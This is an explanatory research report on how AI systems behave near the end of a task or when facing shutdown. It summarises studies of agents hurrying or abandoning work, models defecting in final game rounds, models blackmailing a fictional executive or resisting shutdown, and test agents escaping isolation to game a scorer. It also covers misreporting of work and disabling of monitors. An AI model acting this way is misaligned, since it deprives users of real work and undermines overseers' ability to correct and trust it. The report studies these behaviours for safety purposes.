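Some AI systems behave differently as an interaction nears its end, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they do so to save effort. Coding agents have rushed or abandoned jobs when they seemed to be running out of space. In repeated games, some models cooperate until the last round and then defect. In these cases, the AI system continues after the task or game ends. The next section covers tests in which the system itself faces shutdown or replacement.

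### Hurrying as the context window fills up

An agent on a long job can eventually fill its context window, which is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that when the company used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its coding agent, Devin, the model began summarizing its progress and hurrying to finish as the window filled up. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even though it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

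Cognition called this "context anxiety." The name describes the model's behavior and doesn't imply that it feels anxious. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the behavior, so the engineers added reminders at the end as well. They also found that the model worked normally when they turned on a context window of one million tokens but never let it use more than 200,000.

An agent that has used 150,000 tokens has filled three quarters of a 200,000-token window, but only 15% of a million-token one. With Cognition's cap, it can use another 50,000 tokens in either case, so the workaround changed how much room the model appeared to have without changing the real limit. Cognition gives no figures for how often the shortcuts happened before or after the change, so this is an engineering observation, not a controlled experiment.

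Anthropic's own prompting guide describes the same behavior, saying that Sonnet 4.5 can track its remaining tokens and may try to wrap up work as it approaches the limit. Some operators use software that summarizes old text or saves it to files so that the agent can keep working after the context window fills. The guide advises them to tell the model about this and includes a sample prompt that forbids it to stop early because of its token budget.

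An engineer at Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up too early even when the software summarized the earlier conversation and let the same agent continue. The engineer had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with written notes on what the last one had done and what came next.

### Giving up on a long puzzle

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, looked for context anxiety in six models using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The minimum number of moves for *n* disks is 2^n − 1, which is 7 for three disks and 4,095 for twelve.

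Igbinedion and colleagues gave each model 270 puzzles. A panel of language models then checked each model's reasoning for remarks that the task was too long or beyond the model's limits. The researchers attributed a failure to anxiety if the model made such a remark and abandoned the puzzle, and to lack of ability if it tried and got the answer wrong. They attributed 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures to anxiety and 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 5.1% of those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

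Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had trouble with, gave up in only 10.7% of its puzzle failures. The two studies may be measuring different things, since Cognition saw a model rush the end of a long job, while the puzzle mostly shows whether a model will take on a long job at all. The puzzle study also counts a model as giving up only when it mentions its limits, so it would miss silent shortcuts.

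After adjusting for the model and the size of the puzzle, Igbinedion and colleagues found that accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained signs of anxiety. Correct answers with those signs were also about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer. They think the worry makes models less efficient. But the causation could run the other way, since a struggling model writes more and so has more chances to mention running out of room.

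The researchers also think that models give up because they overestimate how long a solution will be. Models that showed anxiety overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the models gave these estimates after they had finished, so the estimates don't show what they would have estimated before giving up. Some models may also have estimated the length of a full solution instead of the tokens they had used. If a full solution takes 20,000 tokens and a model stops after 5,000, a correct estimate for the full solution would count as overestimating by a factor of four.

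Giving up may also have been reasonable on some of the largest puzzles. At a rough guess of ten tokens per move, writing out 4,095 moves takes about 41,000 tokens. A model that worked out every move before writing out the full list would need about 82,000. Igbinedion and colleagues consider all of their puzzles well within the typical limit for modern models, which they put at 60,000 to 128,000 tokens, but 82,000 would exceed the lower end of that range.

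### Shirking, budgeting or habit?

Context anxiety often seems to produce extra work. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 wrote more summaries when its context window was shorter, and sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. A model trying to save effort would be unlikely to write long summaries that nobody had asked for, so a model that hurries near its limit may not be shirking.

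Cognition's workaround is some evidence against shirking, but it doesn't rule it out. Writing a token took the same work with either context window, so a simple dislike of writing tokens can't explain why the shortcuts stopped. But an agent that behaves well only while it has something to lose later might also work harder if the end seemed further off.

The model might instead be budgeting sensibly but wrongly believe it is almost out of space. If it were right, finishing a smaller version of the job could be better than stopping halfway through a larger one. This would explain why appearing to have more space helped, and why the model wrote notes that a successor could use.

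Budgeting is a less convincing explanation for refusing a puzzle. A model that doesn't try gets no points, and it usually has nothing else to use its tokens for, so it loses little by trying. Such refusals look more like a habit from training. A habit would also explain why Cognition had to repeat its instructions, and why Sonnet 4.5 kept wrapping up early after its software had freed some space, though Sonnet 4.5 might instead have kept underestimating the space it had.

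Igbinedion and colleagues showed that more training can change the behavior. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of successful reasoning that contained no concerns about space. They used puzzles with even numbers of disks for training and odd numbers for testing, so the model couldn't repeat memorized solutions.

| Disks | Signs of anxiety before | After | Accuracy before | After |
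|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The worry fell much more than the errors did. If this test used 30 puzzles of each size, as the main experiment did, the model solved two more puzzles with five disks and one more with seven. With seven disks, the model apparently went from giving up on puzzles it couldn't solve to trying them and failing.

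As a check, Igbinedion and colleagues trained another copy on correct reasoning without removing the examples that mentioned a lack of space. Its accuracy at five disks was only 46.7%, so the filtering seems to have mattered on that task. It mattered less for finding the shortest path through a small grid, where accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0% with filtered training and to 23.3% with unfiltered training.

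The success of this training doesn't prove that the original behavior was a habit, since training could also have changed how the model estimates its remaining space. To separate the explanations, a researcher could give an agent a reliable count of its remaining tokens and separately vary how much a good result is worth to it:

| Explanation | If an accurate count shows plenty of room | If success is worth more, with no new information about room |
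|---|---|---|
| Effort cost | It may still cut corners | It works more thoroughly |
| Budgeting on a false belief | It stops hurrying | It still hurries |
| Habit | It still hurries | It still hurries |

The second column would require a reward that the agent responds to. The experiments with promised payments showed that promising a reward in the prompt may not be enough.

### Do newer models still hurry?

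Anthropic reports that its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed that behavior on its own," so the engineer who had needed fresh agents for Sonnet 4.5 ran Opus 4.5 in one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behavior was gone when Opus 4.5 ran in the same software, and reports that the resets had become "dead weight."

If the hurry came from an effort cost that all language models share, Opus 4.5 should have hurried too. Its improvement suggests that the cause was particular to Sonnet 4.5, probably something in its training. But neither account gives measurements, and Anthropic is describing its own product. Anthropic has released several models since then, and a company's experience with Opus 4.5 doesn't show how those behave.

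### Games with a known last round

A context window has no fixed last move, and the model can be wrong about how much room is left. In a repeated game, researchers can tell a model exactly when the game will end. They usually use the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

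In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. When the same players meet again, defecting can lead the other player to stop cooperating. That threat disappears in a known last round, so selfish players should defect there. By backward induction, as with the contractor and the ten monthly jobs, they should then defect in every earlier round too. People don't play this way. They cooperate less as the game goes on, but typically 10% to 20% of them still cooperate in the final round.

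That human benchmark comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which compared 25 models from seven developers. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, the prompt stated the number of rounds and showed the full history. Affonso found three patterns:

| Model | Developer | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
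|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 99% to 100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | Under 2.7% | Under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9, then stopped completely. In their reasoning, Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation in earlier rounds, but switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in the last one. Affonso compares this endgame effect to a theory in which a player builds a good reputation to exploit it at the end.

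GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates, so it has almost no cooperation to withdraw as the end approaches. It is also one of OpenAI's smallest models, so it doesn't fairly represent the company's models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time overall.

The Claude models are harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that they treat cooperation as valuable in itself, because their reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But he acknowledges that they might not apply backward induction to the decision.

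Their decline from almost 100% to 57% may not be an endgame effect. Affonso tested the leading models against simple programs with fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a defection. If about 60% of its opponents cooperated in round 9, these rates alone would predict about 57% cooperation in round 10, without the model treating the last round differently.

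The opponents' behavior can't explain Gemini's sudden drop to zero in the same way, unless nearly all of them defected in round 9. Affonso ran the leading models only once in each combination of game and opponent, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But every model played at least 56 games of this kind, and a model with a 10% chance of cooperating in each last round would very probably have cooperated at least once in 56 games.

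### Gradual declines and no decline at all

An endgame effect can also build up gradually. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave Gemini Pro agents two repeated games in which each agent chooses a number, such as a bid for a share of some resource. Agents all do better if they keep their numbers low, but each is tempted to raise its own. Yao and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and fitted equations to their choices. In those equations, the weight an agent puts on other agents' payoffs is multiplied by

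rounds remaining / total rounds.

This factor is 0.5 with five of ten rounds left and zero at the end. Yao and colleagues say it reflects explicit backward induction in the agents' reasoning. The equation summarizes their interpretation and doesn't independently test it. The prompt for their cooperation experiment also coached the agents to try low bids and punish anyone who exploited them. Still, the agents evidently used information about the approaching end.

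Smaller models may not do this. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in a *public goods game*. Four players each receive 20 tokens of play money every round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 but earns the group 1.6. Human players start by giving about half of their tokens and give about 0.91 fewer tokens each round.

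The models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated probability of continuing than when it had a fixed end. But when the prompt told the model which round was last, it generally didn't give less in that round. Teo saw a drop at only one randomness setting, couldn't reproduce it, and treated it as noise.

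Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response suited to the type of game instead of working out what to do in each round. A model that simply valued cooperation might also keep giving in the last round, but it's less clear why a fixed end would make it give less throughout. Teo suggests that the last-round defections in Affonso's data come from more capable models. That may be right, but the two studies also used different models and largely different games, so the difference might have another cause.

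### When the players don't know which round is last

A model can react to the last round only if it knows which round that is. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects the pair's own earlier paper, which had overlooked this. Seven models played a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds. The prompt gave the current round number but not the total number of rounds.

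The models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with what backward induction predicts for a game with a known end, so the models seemed to be cooperating despite a strong incentive not to. But they didn't know that round 15 was the last, so they might have cooperated because they expected to be punished in round 16 if they didn't.

A short calculation shows that even a completely selfish player might cooperate. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that a player who defects once will face defection forever after. With the payoffs above, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting now is worth 5 points at once and then 1 point in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

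3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A selfish player who expects at least an even chance of another round can therefore do best by cooperating. The same player would defect in a round it knew to be the last, so cooperation in a secretly final round reveals nothing about what it would do at a known end.

The original data also contained false defections. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by Moonshot's model Kimi K2. The recorded cooperation rate fell to 76%, mostly because of these empty answers. Anyone looking for misbehavior near the end of a game could have mistaken them for deliberate defections.

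### What last-round defection implies about effort

When Gemini 3 Pro defects in round 10, it writes one letter instead of another, which takes no less work. Defecting earns it 2 extra points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. So an AI system can change its behavior in the last period even when the change saves no effort. In the earlier model, the effort cost *c* is zero and *V* falls to zero, while the gain *b* is a higher score.

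The same incentive can produce behavior that looks like shirking, as in the laboratory job with a known last round. A player who kept all 20 tokens at the end of the public goods game would save play money but no effort.

These games are weaker evidence about misbehavior. Yao and colleagues instructed their agents to maximize their own total payoff, so an agent that defected at the end would have been doing what its principal asked. To show misbehavior toward a principal, an experiment would need to include an instruction that the agent followed in early rounds but broke in the last one.

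Models may also be repeating textbook answers. The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma is a standard exercise in game theory, and a model could easily have learned from its training data that the right answer is to defect in the last round. Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters and described the payoffs in words, so a model couldn't rely on the labels "cooperate" and "defect," but it could still recognize the game from its payoffs.

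Some evidence suggests that models apply such lessons without checking whether they fit. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four older models play a ten-round public goods game with punishments. Some groups first played shorter games that reward defection, and then received strategic lessons that another model had written about those games. One agent cited these lessons as its reason for defecting in the first round of the longer game, although cooperation could have been profitable there. They found this kind of pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they coded from the group with the full set of lessons, but in less than 5% when they replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully. Agents that had played no earlier games often gave generic textbook reasoning that mostly ignored how the other players had behaved.

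Researchers could test whether a model is repeating the textbook solution by changing the payoffs so that cooperation scores higher than defection in the last round. A model that weighs its incentives should then cooperate, while one that repeats the textbook solution would still defect. Researchers could also present the same incentives as office work, with no mention of a game. If a model that defects in round 10 behaved well on the last day of the office project, its behavior in the game would be a poor guide to how it behaves at work.

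## What do AI systems do when told they will be shut down or replaced?

In tests from 2025, many AI systems blackmailed a fictional executive or got around a shutdown when they learned they were about to stop running. Newer systems seldom do so in similar tests, although some keep working after an order to stop. Most of this behavior looks like pursuit of an assigned goal. A few results suggest that some models also try to keep running for its own sake, but this evidence is limited and partly conflicting.

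### Separating the goal from the threat

The most informative experiment is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes how Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to an imaginary firm's email. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal.

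Lynch and colleagues varied two possible reasons for misbehaving. The model's assigned goal could agree or conflict with the company's plans, and the company might or might not intend to replace the model. That gives four combinations:

| | The company won't replace the model | The company will replace the model |
|---|---|---|
| Goals agree | Two models still made coercive threats, in a later study by another researcher | Many models blackmailed the executive |
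| Goals conflict | All 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time | Six models blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs |

When the goals conflicted but nobody threatened the model, a competitor emailed to ask for confidential plans. According to Lawfare, the researchers made clear to the model that the company wouldn't punish or replace it for refusing, and that leaking wouldn't improve its standing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked 4% of the time, GPT-4o 6%, and other models more often. In terms of this report's earlier model, the researchers had removed anything the agent could gain or lose through its position, leaving the assigned goal, such as advancing American interests, which the leak would serve. This looks like goal pursuit, and it happened without a last period. Some of the leaks could also have come from a general tendency to comply with emailed requests.

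It is harder to explain why models blackmailed someone when they faced replacement but no conflict over goals. The Decoder reports that many models did so even when the company was replacing them only for performance reasons. A news report, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, adds that blackmail was less common, but still occurred, when the replacement had the same goals as the current model. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) argues that an agent that cares only about its goal should be indifferent to a replacement that works equally well. He infers that these models were responding to a threat to themselves.

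That follows only if the model believes the replacement is as good. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 to a model that expects to succeed 80% of the time. It gains nothing by staying if it expects its replacement to do equally well, but staying is worth 1 if it puts the replacement's chances at 70%. It then has a continuation value even though it doesn't care about itself. The models' stated reasons for blackmail included distrust of the replacement, which fits this account, though such reasons aren't always the real ones.

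When a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement were both present, the rates were very high. The table also gives results from a more extreme test, in which the model could let the executive die by blocking a call for help:

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Let the executive die |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
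| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

The blackmail figures come from VentureBeat and, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the others. DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed least often of the six but let the executive die most often, so the scores don't measure a single trait such as ruthlessness. Not every model behaved this way. In versions of the test that the researchers adapted for each model, Particle.news gives blackmail rates of 9% for OpenAI's o3, 1% for its o4-mini and 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

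If conflict and threat are the only reasons for misconduct, models should not misbehave when both are absent. But Hryszko cites a 2025 study by Gomez in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still used sensitive information to pressure people under those conditions. Neither a goal nor a wish to survive explains that very well. Finding compromising information in an inbox may itself have prompted some models to use it.

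These results can't show how much each reason adds to misconduct. The test without a threat measured leaks, while the test with both reasons measured blackmail, and one of these acts might be easier for a model to justify than the other. A cleaner experiment would offer the same opportunity for misconduct with both reasons present, with each one alone, and with neither.

The blackmail also differs from a mayor's theft before leaving office, because the models were trying to prevent the last period, like the presidents who rewrote constitutions to stay in office. The executive was already going to dismiss the models, so the threat of dismissal couldn't deter them.

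### Working on after a shutdown warning

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, tested shutdown more directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the experiment, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published. Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems. Partway through, they were told that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Schlatter's team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

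These models did extra work to get around the shutdown, and then did more math. An agent that disliked effort would have had good reason to let the shutdown happen, because it would have ended a tedious job early.

Models resisted shutdown less often when they were explicitly told to allow it. Chin reports that in Palisade's first trials, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without such an instruction and in 7 of 100 with it. In the later experiment, an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

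Schlatter and colleagues also tested an even stricter order, which said that shutting down took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 resisted this order 2% of the time, while Chin reports about 90%. They may be describing different versions of the experiment.

For OpenAI's models, the effect of the instruction to allow shutdown suggests that most of the resistance arose because the user had asked for answers to the problems without saying whether the shutdown mattered more. The instruction settled that without changing what a model would lose by stopping, so a model that mainly wanted to keep running should have gone on resisting. The models could still have had a weaker wish to keep running, which obedience outweighed once the order was clear.

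Palisade also told some models that they would never run again. They resisted more, according to Chin, who gives no figure. Palisade called this "survival behavior," but a model whose only goal was to finish the math problems might react the same way, because a permanent shutdown would prevent it from ever finishing them, whereas it might finish them later if it were run again.

Thorstad reports that a Google DeepMind team gave three leading models Palisade's stricter shutdown requests and added the reason that a more capable system would replace them after they were wiped. The models stopped resisting altogether. This result fits badly with a wish to survive, because a model with that wish should have found the news worse than an unexplained shutdown. The news might have reassured a model that wanted the work done, since a better system would be taking over. The models also stopped resisting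 altogether when the team instead explained exactly how to comply.

The two findings about permanent shutdown can both be true because the models were told different things about their work. An experiment could separate the motive to survive from the motive to complete the task by announcing a permanent shutdown only after the model has finished all its problems. Any resistance then couldn't be an attempt to finish them. If some models did resist, developers' promises to preserve retired models might give them less reason to.

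Chin relays another explanation that Palisade has suggested. Developers often train models on math and coding tasks by rewarding correct final answers, which could teach a model to work around obstacles to an answer, including a shutdown. Such a model wouldn't need to weigh what it loses by stopping, because it would treat the shutdown as just another obstacle, like a missing file.

### How the rates have moved since 2024

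In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported similar behavior in OpenAI's o1, a model that is now several generations old. Chin writes that o1 received a strongly worded goal and then found messages saying that it would soon be replaced. It tried to copy itself and interfere with its successor in about 2% of tests, and to disable a system that monitored it in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1% of tests. Apollo meant to test what o1 was able to do, not what it was inclined to do.

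In the 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 96% of the time. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's evaluation for this kind of misconduct.

A score of zero on a misbehavior test is weaker evidence of good behavior if the developer trained the model on similar scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios similar to the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. The researchers then trained on material less like the test, including principles for AI conduct and stories about AI characters who behave well. According to Chin, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result is more encouraging because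 the model was less likely to have learned only how to pass the test.

Models can stop blackmailing executives without becoming reliable in general. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code, assisted with fraud, mislabeled material or coached whistleblowers.

Hryszko reran a simplified version of the blackmail scenario on four older models in 2026, with 200 trials per model under a neutral description of the company. GPT-4o never used coercion, Claude Opus 4 did so in 2.0% of trials, Grok 4 in 5.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.5%. The 2025 rates were much higher, at 96% for Opus 4 and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hryszko suggests that developers may have changed the models, and that his version put less pressure on them because each model read the emails and responded only once. Both studies tested Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,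 so the difference is little evidence of whether newer generations are better, but it does show that high rates in one version of a scenario may not carry over to another.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), the broadest test of recent models, inserted orders to stop into records of AI agents at work. It drew on two collections of programming tasks and one of real developers' sessions, and tried six wordings of the order at ten points in each record. This made 63,000 trials across seven models. Each model could check whether an order came from its authorized operator.

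The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply at most 0.3% of the time in all three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, failed to comply 11.7% of the time on one set of tasks.

These rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's 88% to 95%, because Palisade at first only warned the models it tested and did not order them to comply. Palisade's results with an instruction to comply are a closer comparison. OpenAI's models had rates of 0% to 2% in those tests, about the same as now. xAI's Grok may have improved, from 72% for Grok 4 to at most 0.4% for Grok 4.6, though the tasks and the ways of resisting differ.

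### Why do the newer models keep working?

Biyani and colleagues also tried different explanations for stopping, which gives some evidence about motive. In the developers' sessions, models ignored 2.7% of plain orders to stop, but only 0.3% of messages saying that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. Neither message threatened the model's existence, but the second made the work pointless. We would expect this difference if models continue in order to complete a task.

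The models ignored a human overseer's order to terminate "immediately" only 0.4% of the time, so mentioning termination doesn't seem to provoke resistance by itself. The differences come from a few models, however. Qwen ignored the plain order 18.2% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the seven-model average for that order.

The models also often mentioned their tasks when explaining what they did. A separate AI system sorted their reasons and found that the model had put its task first in 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the collection. Some models said they were nearly finished. Moonshot's Kimi K3 responded like the hurried coding agents in the previous section. When it learned that it had used 95% of its token budget and had to stop at once, it wrote that it should quickly apply a fix before the budget ran out.

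Suspicion was another common reason. On the set of tasks with the most failures, the models remarked in 39% of failures that the order looked suspicious, and most of those remarks were Qwen's. Such suspicion is reasonable, because outsiders can hide false instructions in the files that an agent reads. In an earlier round, Biyani and colleagues gave the models no way to check an order. Fable 5 then ignored 23.0% of real orders on that set of tasks, up from none, but it obeyed only 1 of 32 false orders hidden in its data. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored 4.0% of real orders and obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones. How often a model ignores real orders may therefore reflect how hard it is to trick.

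Suspicion that the order was fake can't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had checked the order and learned that it was genuine.

### Objections to the tests

Critics say that these scenarios are too artificial to reveal how AI systems behave at work. Anthropic partly agrees, and Fortune (2025) reports that it called the test in which models could let an executive die "extremely contrived." The blackmail test also left the model few options, so a model might choose blackmail only because it seemed to be the only solution. Gomez's study supports this explanation. Hryszko reports that when Gomez gave ten models an outside channel for raising concerns, the average blackmail rate fell from 38.7% to 1.2%.

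Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible," which rates the quality of the evidence rather than estimating the risk. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior in real use. The reviewers add that studies with striking results attract more attention, so their selection may lean toward positive findings. An artificial test can show that a model is capable of putting a goal ahead of a clear rule, but not how often it would do so in a real workplace.

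Another objection is that the researchers supplied the goal. Telling a model to advance American interests, or to solve math problems, doesn't give it aims of its own. This seems right, and it limits what we can infer from the tests about Christiano's influence-seekers, which would have acquired their aims in training. Biyani and colleagues say the same of their own tests. But companies also give goals to the AI systems they deploy, so a model that pursues an assigned goal too far is a problem even if it would stop pursuing it when the task ended.

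The models may only be playing a part. They have read many stories in which a machine fights to stay switched on, and a prompt about an affair and a 5 p.m. shutdown resembles those stories. The success of training on stories about well-behaved AI suggests that stories do influence the models. Another of Hryszko's results also supports the role-play explanation. When he kept the goal and the planned replacement the same but told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a trusted colleague of 18 months, its coercion rate fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. If the model had a stable wish to survive, its behavior shouldn't depend so much on whether its colleagues are friendly. But an agent that sends a real threat while playing a part does the same damage as one that means it, and the role-play explanation mainly affects which remedy is likely to work.

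Models may also recognize that they are being tested. This could raise the rate of misbehavior if a model concludes that nobody will be hurt, or lower it if the model concludes that it should behave well. Chin and Hryszko both report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real, which suggests that recognizing a test lowered the rate. This evidence is imperfect because the researchers could only sort the runs by what the model wrote. Coercion also fell under Hryszko's trusting prompt, which included a statement that the situation was not a test.

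The developers' sessions in *ShutdownMod* partly address the concern that models may recognize these scenarios as tests, because the sessions came from real work. Two AI judges rated how likely each transcript was to be a test. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of actual use, while the two sets of programming tasks averaged 0.95 and 0.98. Models did disobey in the more natural sessions, but they may notice different clues than the judges did.

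The later instructions and the DeepMind team's rerun show that ambiguous instructions best explain much of Palisade's original result. Ambiguity is a poorer explanation when a model confirms an order to stop and then carries on. Thorstad also argues that resistance during a math exercise is weak evidence about resistance when continuing would cause a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would also hinder many goals. This fairly limits the forecast, but it doesn't affect the evidence about why models resisted in the exercise.

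### An attack without a threat of replacement

Some of these objections don't apply to misconduct outside such staged dilemmas. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

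The investigators trace the attack largely to tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted route, which OpenAI had not intended. They don't trace it to any threat of shutdown or replacement. An agent with such a task could pass only by cheating, and the agents on the message board looked for a way to cheat that would work for all of them. This resembles the leaks in *Agentic Misalignment*, where models misbehaved to pursue an assigned goal although they faced no threat of replacement.

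The attack also took far more work than giving up would have. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had found a shortcut to the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached them, and they spent days trying to deceive that check. As Redwood Research explains, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks. Even some agents that had almost used up their budgets ran experiments to gather information for others, though doing so was likely to ruin their own task.

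The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the agents' transcripts. They warn that Sol made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. The account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than the account of how much they did.

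## Which last-period misbehavior by AI systems should be monitored?

A company that uses AI systems should monitor nearly every job for taking, which is probably rare but can be very expensive. It should also keep checking the quality of at least a sample of the work. How much to spend on each kind of monitoring depends on how often the misconduct happens, how much damage it does, and how reliably anyone can detect it. Machines don't tire, but this affects only how often they shirk.

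### What each kind of misconduct leaves behind

If an AI service shirks while reviewing 50 contracts for a law firm, the evidence will be in its notes, which will be thin or missing for some contracts. The firm has to read those notes rather than rely on the system's account of its work, which may be wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 breakdowns that developers had objected to. In 22.6% of these breakdowns, the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early.

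The evidence of taking is outside the finished work. The system may have written excellent notes but also opened another client's files, sent documents to an outside address, or signed the firm up for a service that outlasts the job. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents that had to follow a written policy, in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved violations of that policy. Many of those violations may have had nothing to do with taking, but checking only whether the tasks succeeded would have missed them all.

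The firm also needs to know what access the job required. In about 10% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent went beyond the request, for example by treating a question as permission to change the code. An overeager agent and one gathering influence can leave similar logs. Access the task didn't need is more suspicious, especially if the agent keeps using it after the work is done.

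An AI system that holds back to serve a goal performs below its ability on some tasks but not others. Suppose it finds the hidden price increase in 28 of 30 contracts with most suppliers, but in only 2 of 10 with one supplier. If the contracts are equally long and difficult, neither laziness nor lack of skill explains the difference well.

When a company is considering replacing an AI system, the system's advice may contain evidence of misbehavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes models that argue against a shutdown by citing transition risks, sunk costs or the loss of institutional memory. Any of these objections could be correct, so it would be more informative to check whether the model raises the same objections to replacing ordinary software in the same circumstances.

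An agent with a goal of its own may also alter or hide evidence, like the agents in Anthropic's summer 2026 simulations that altered records or hid a code change. An agent that wanted to save effort would have less reason to do this, except to hide that it hadn't done the work.

### An example with invented numbers

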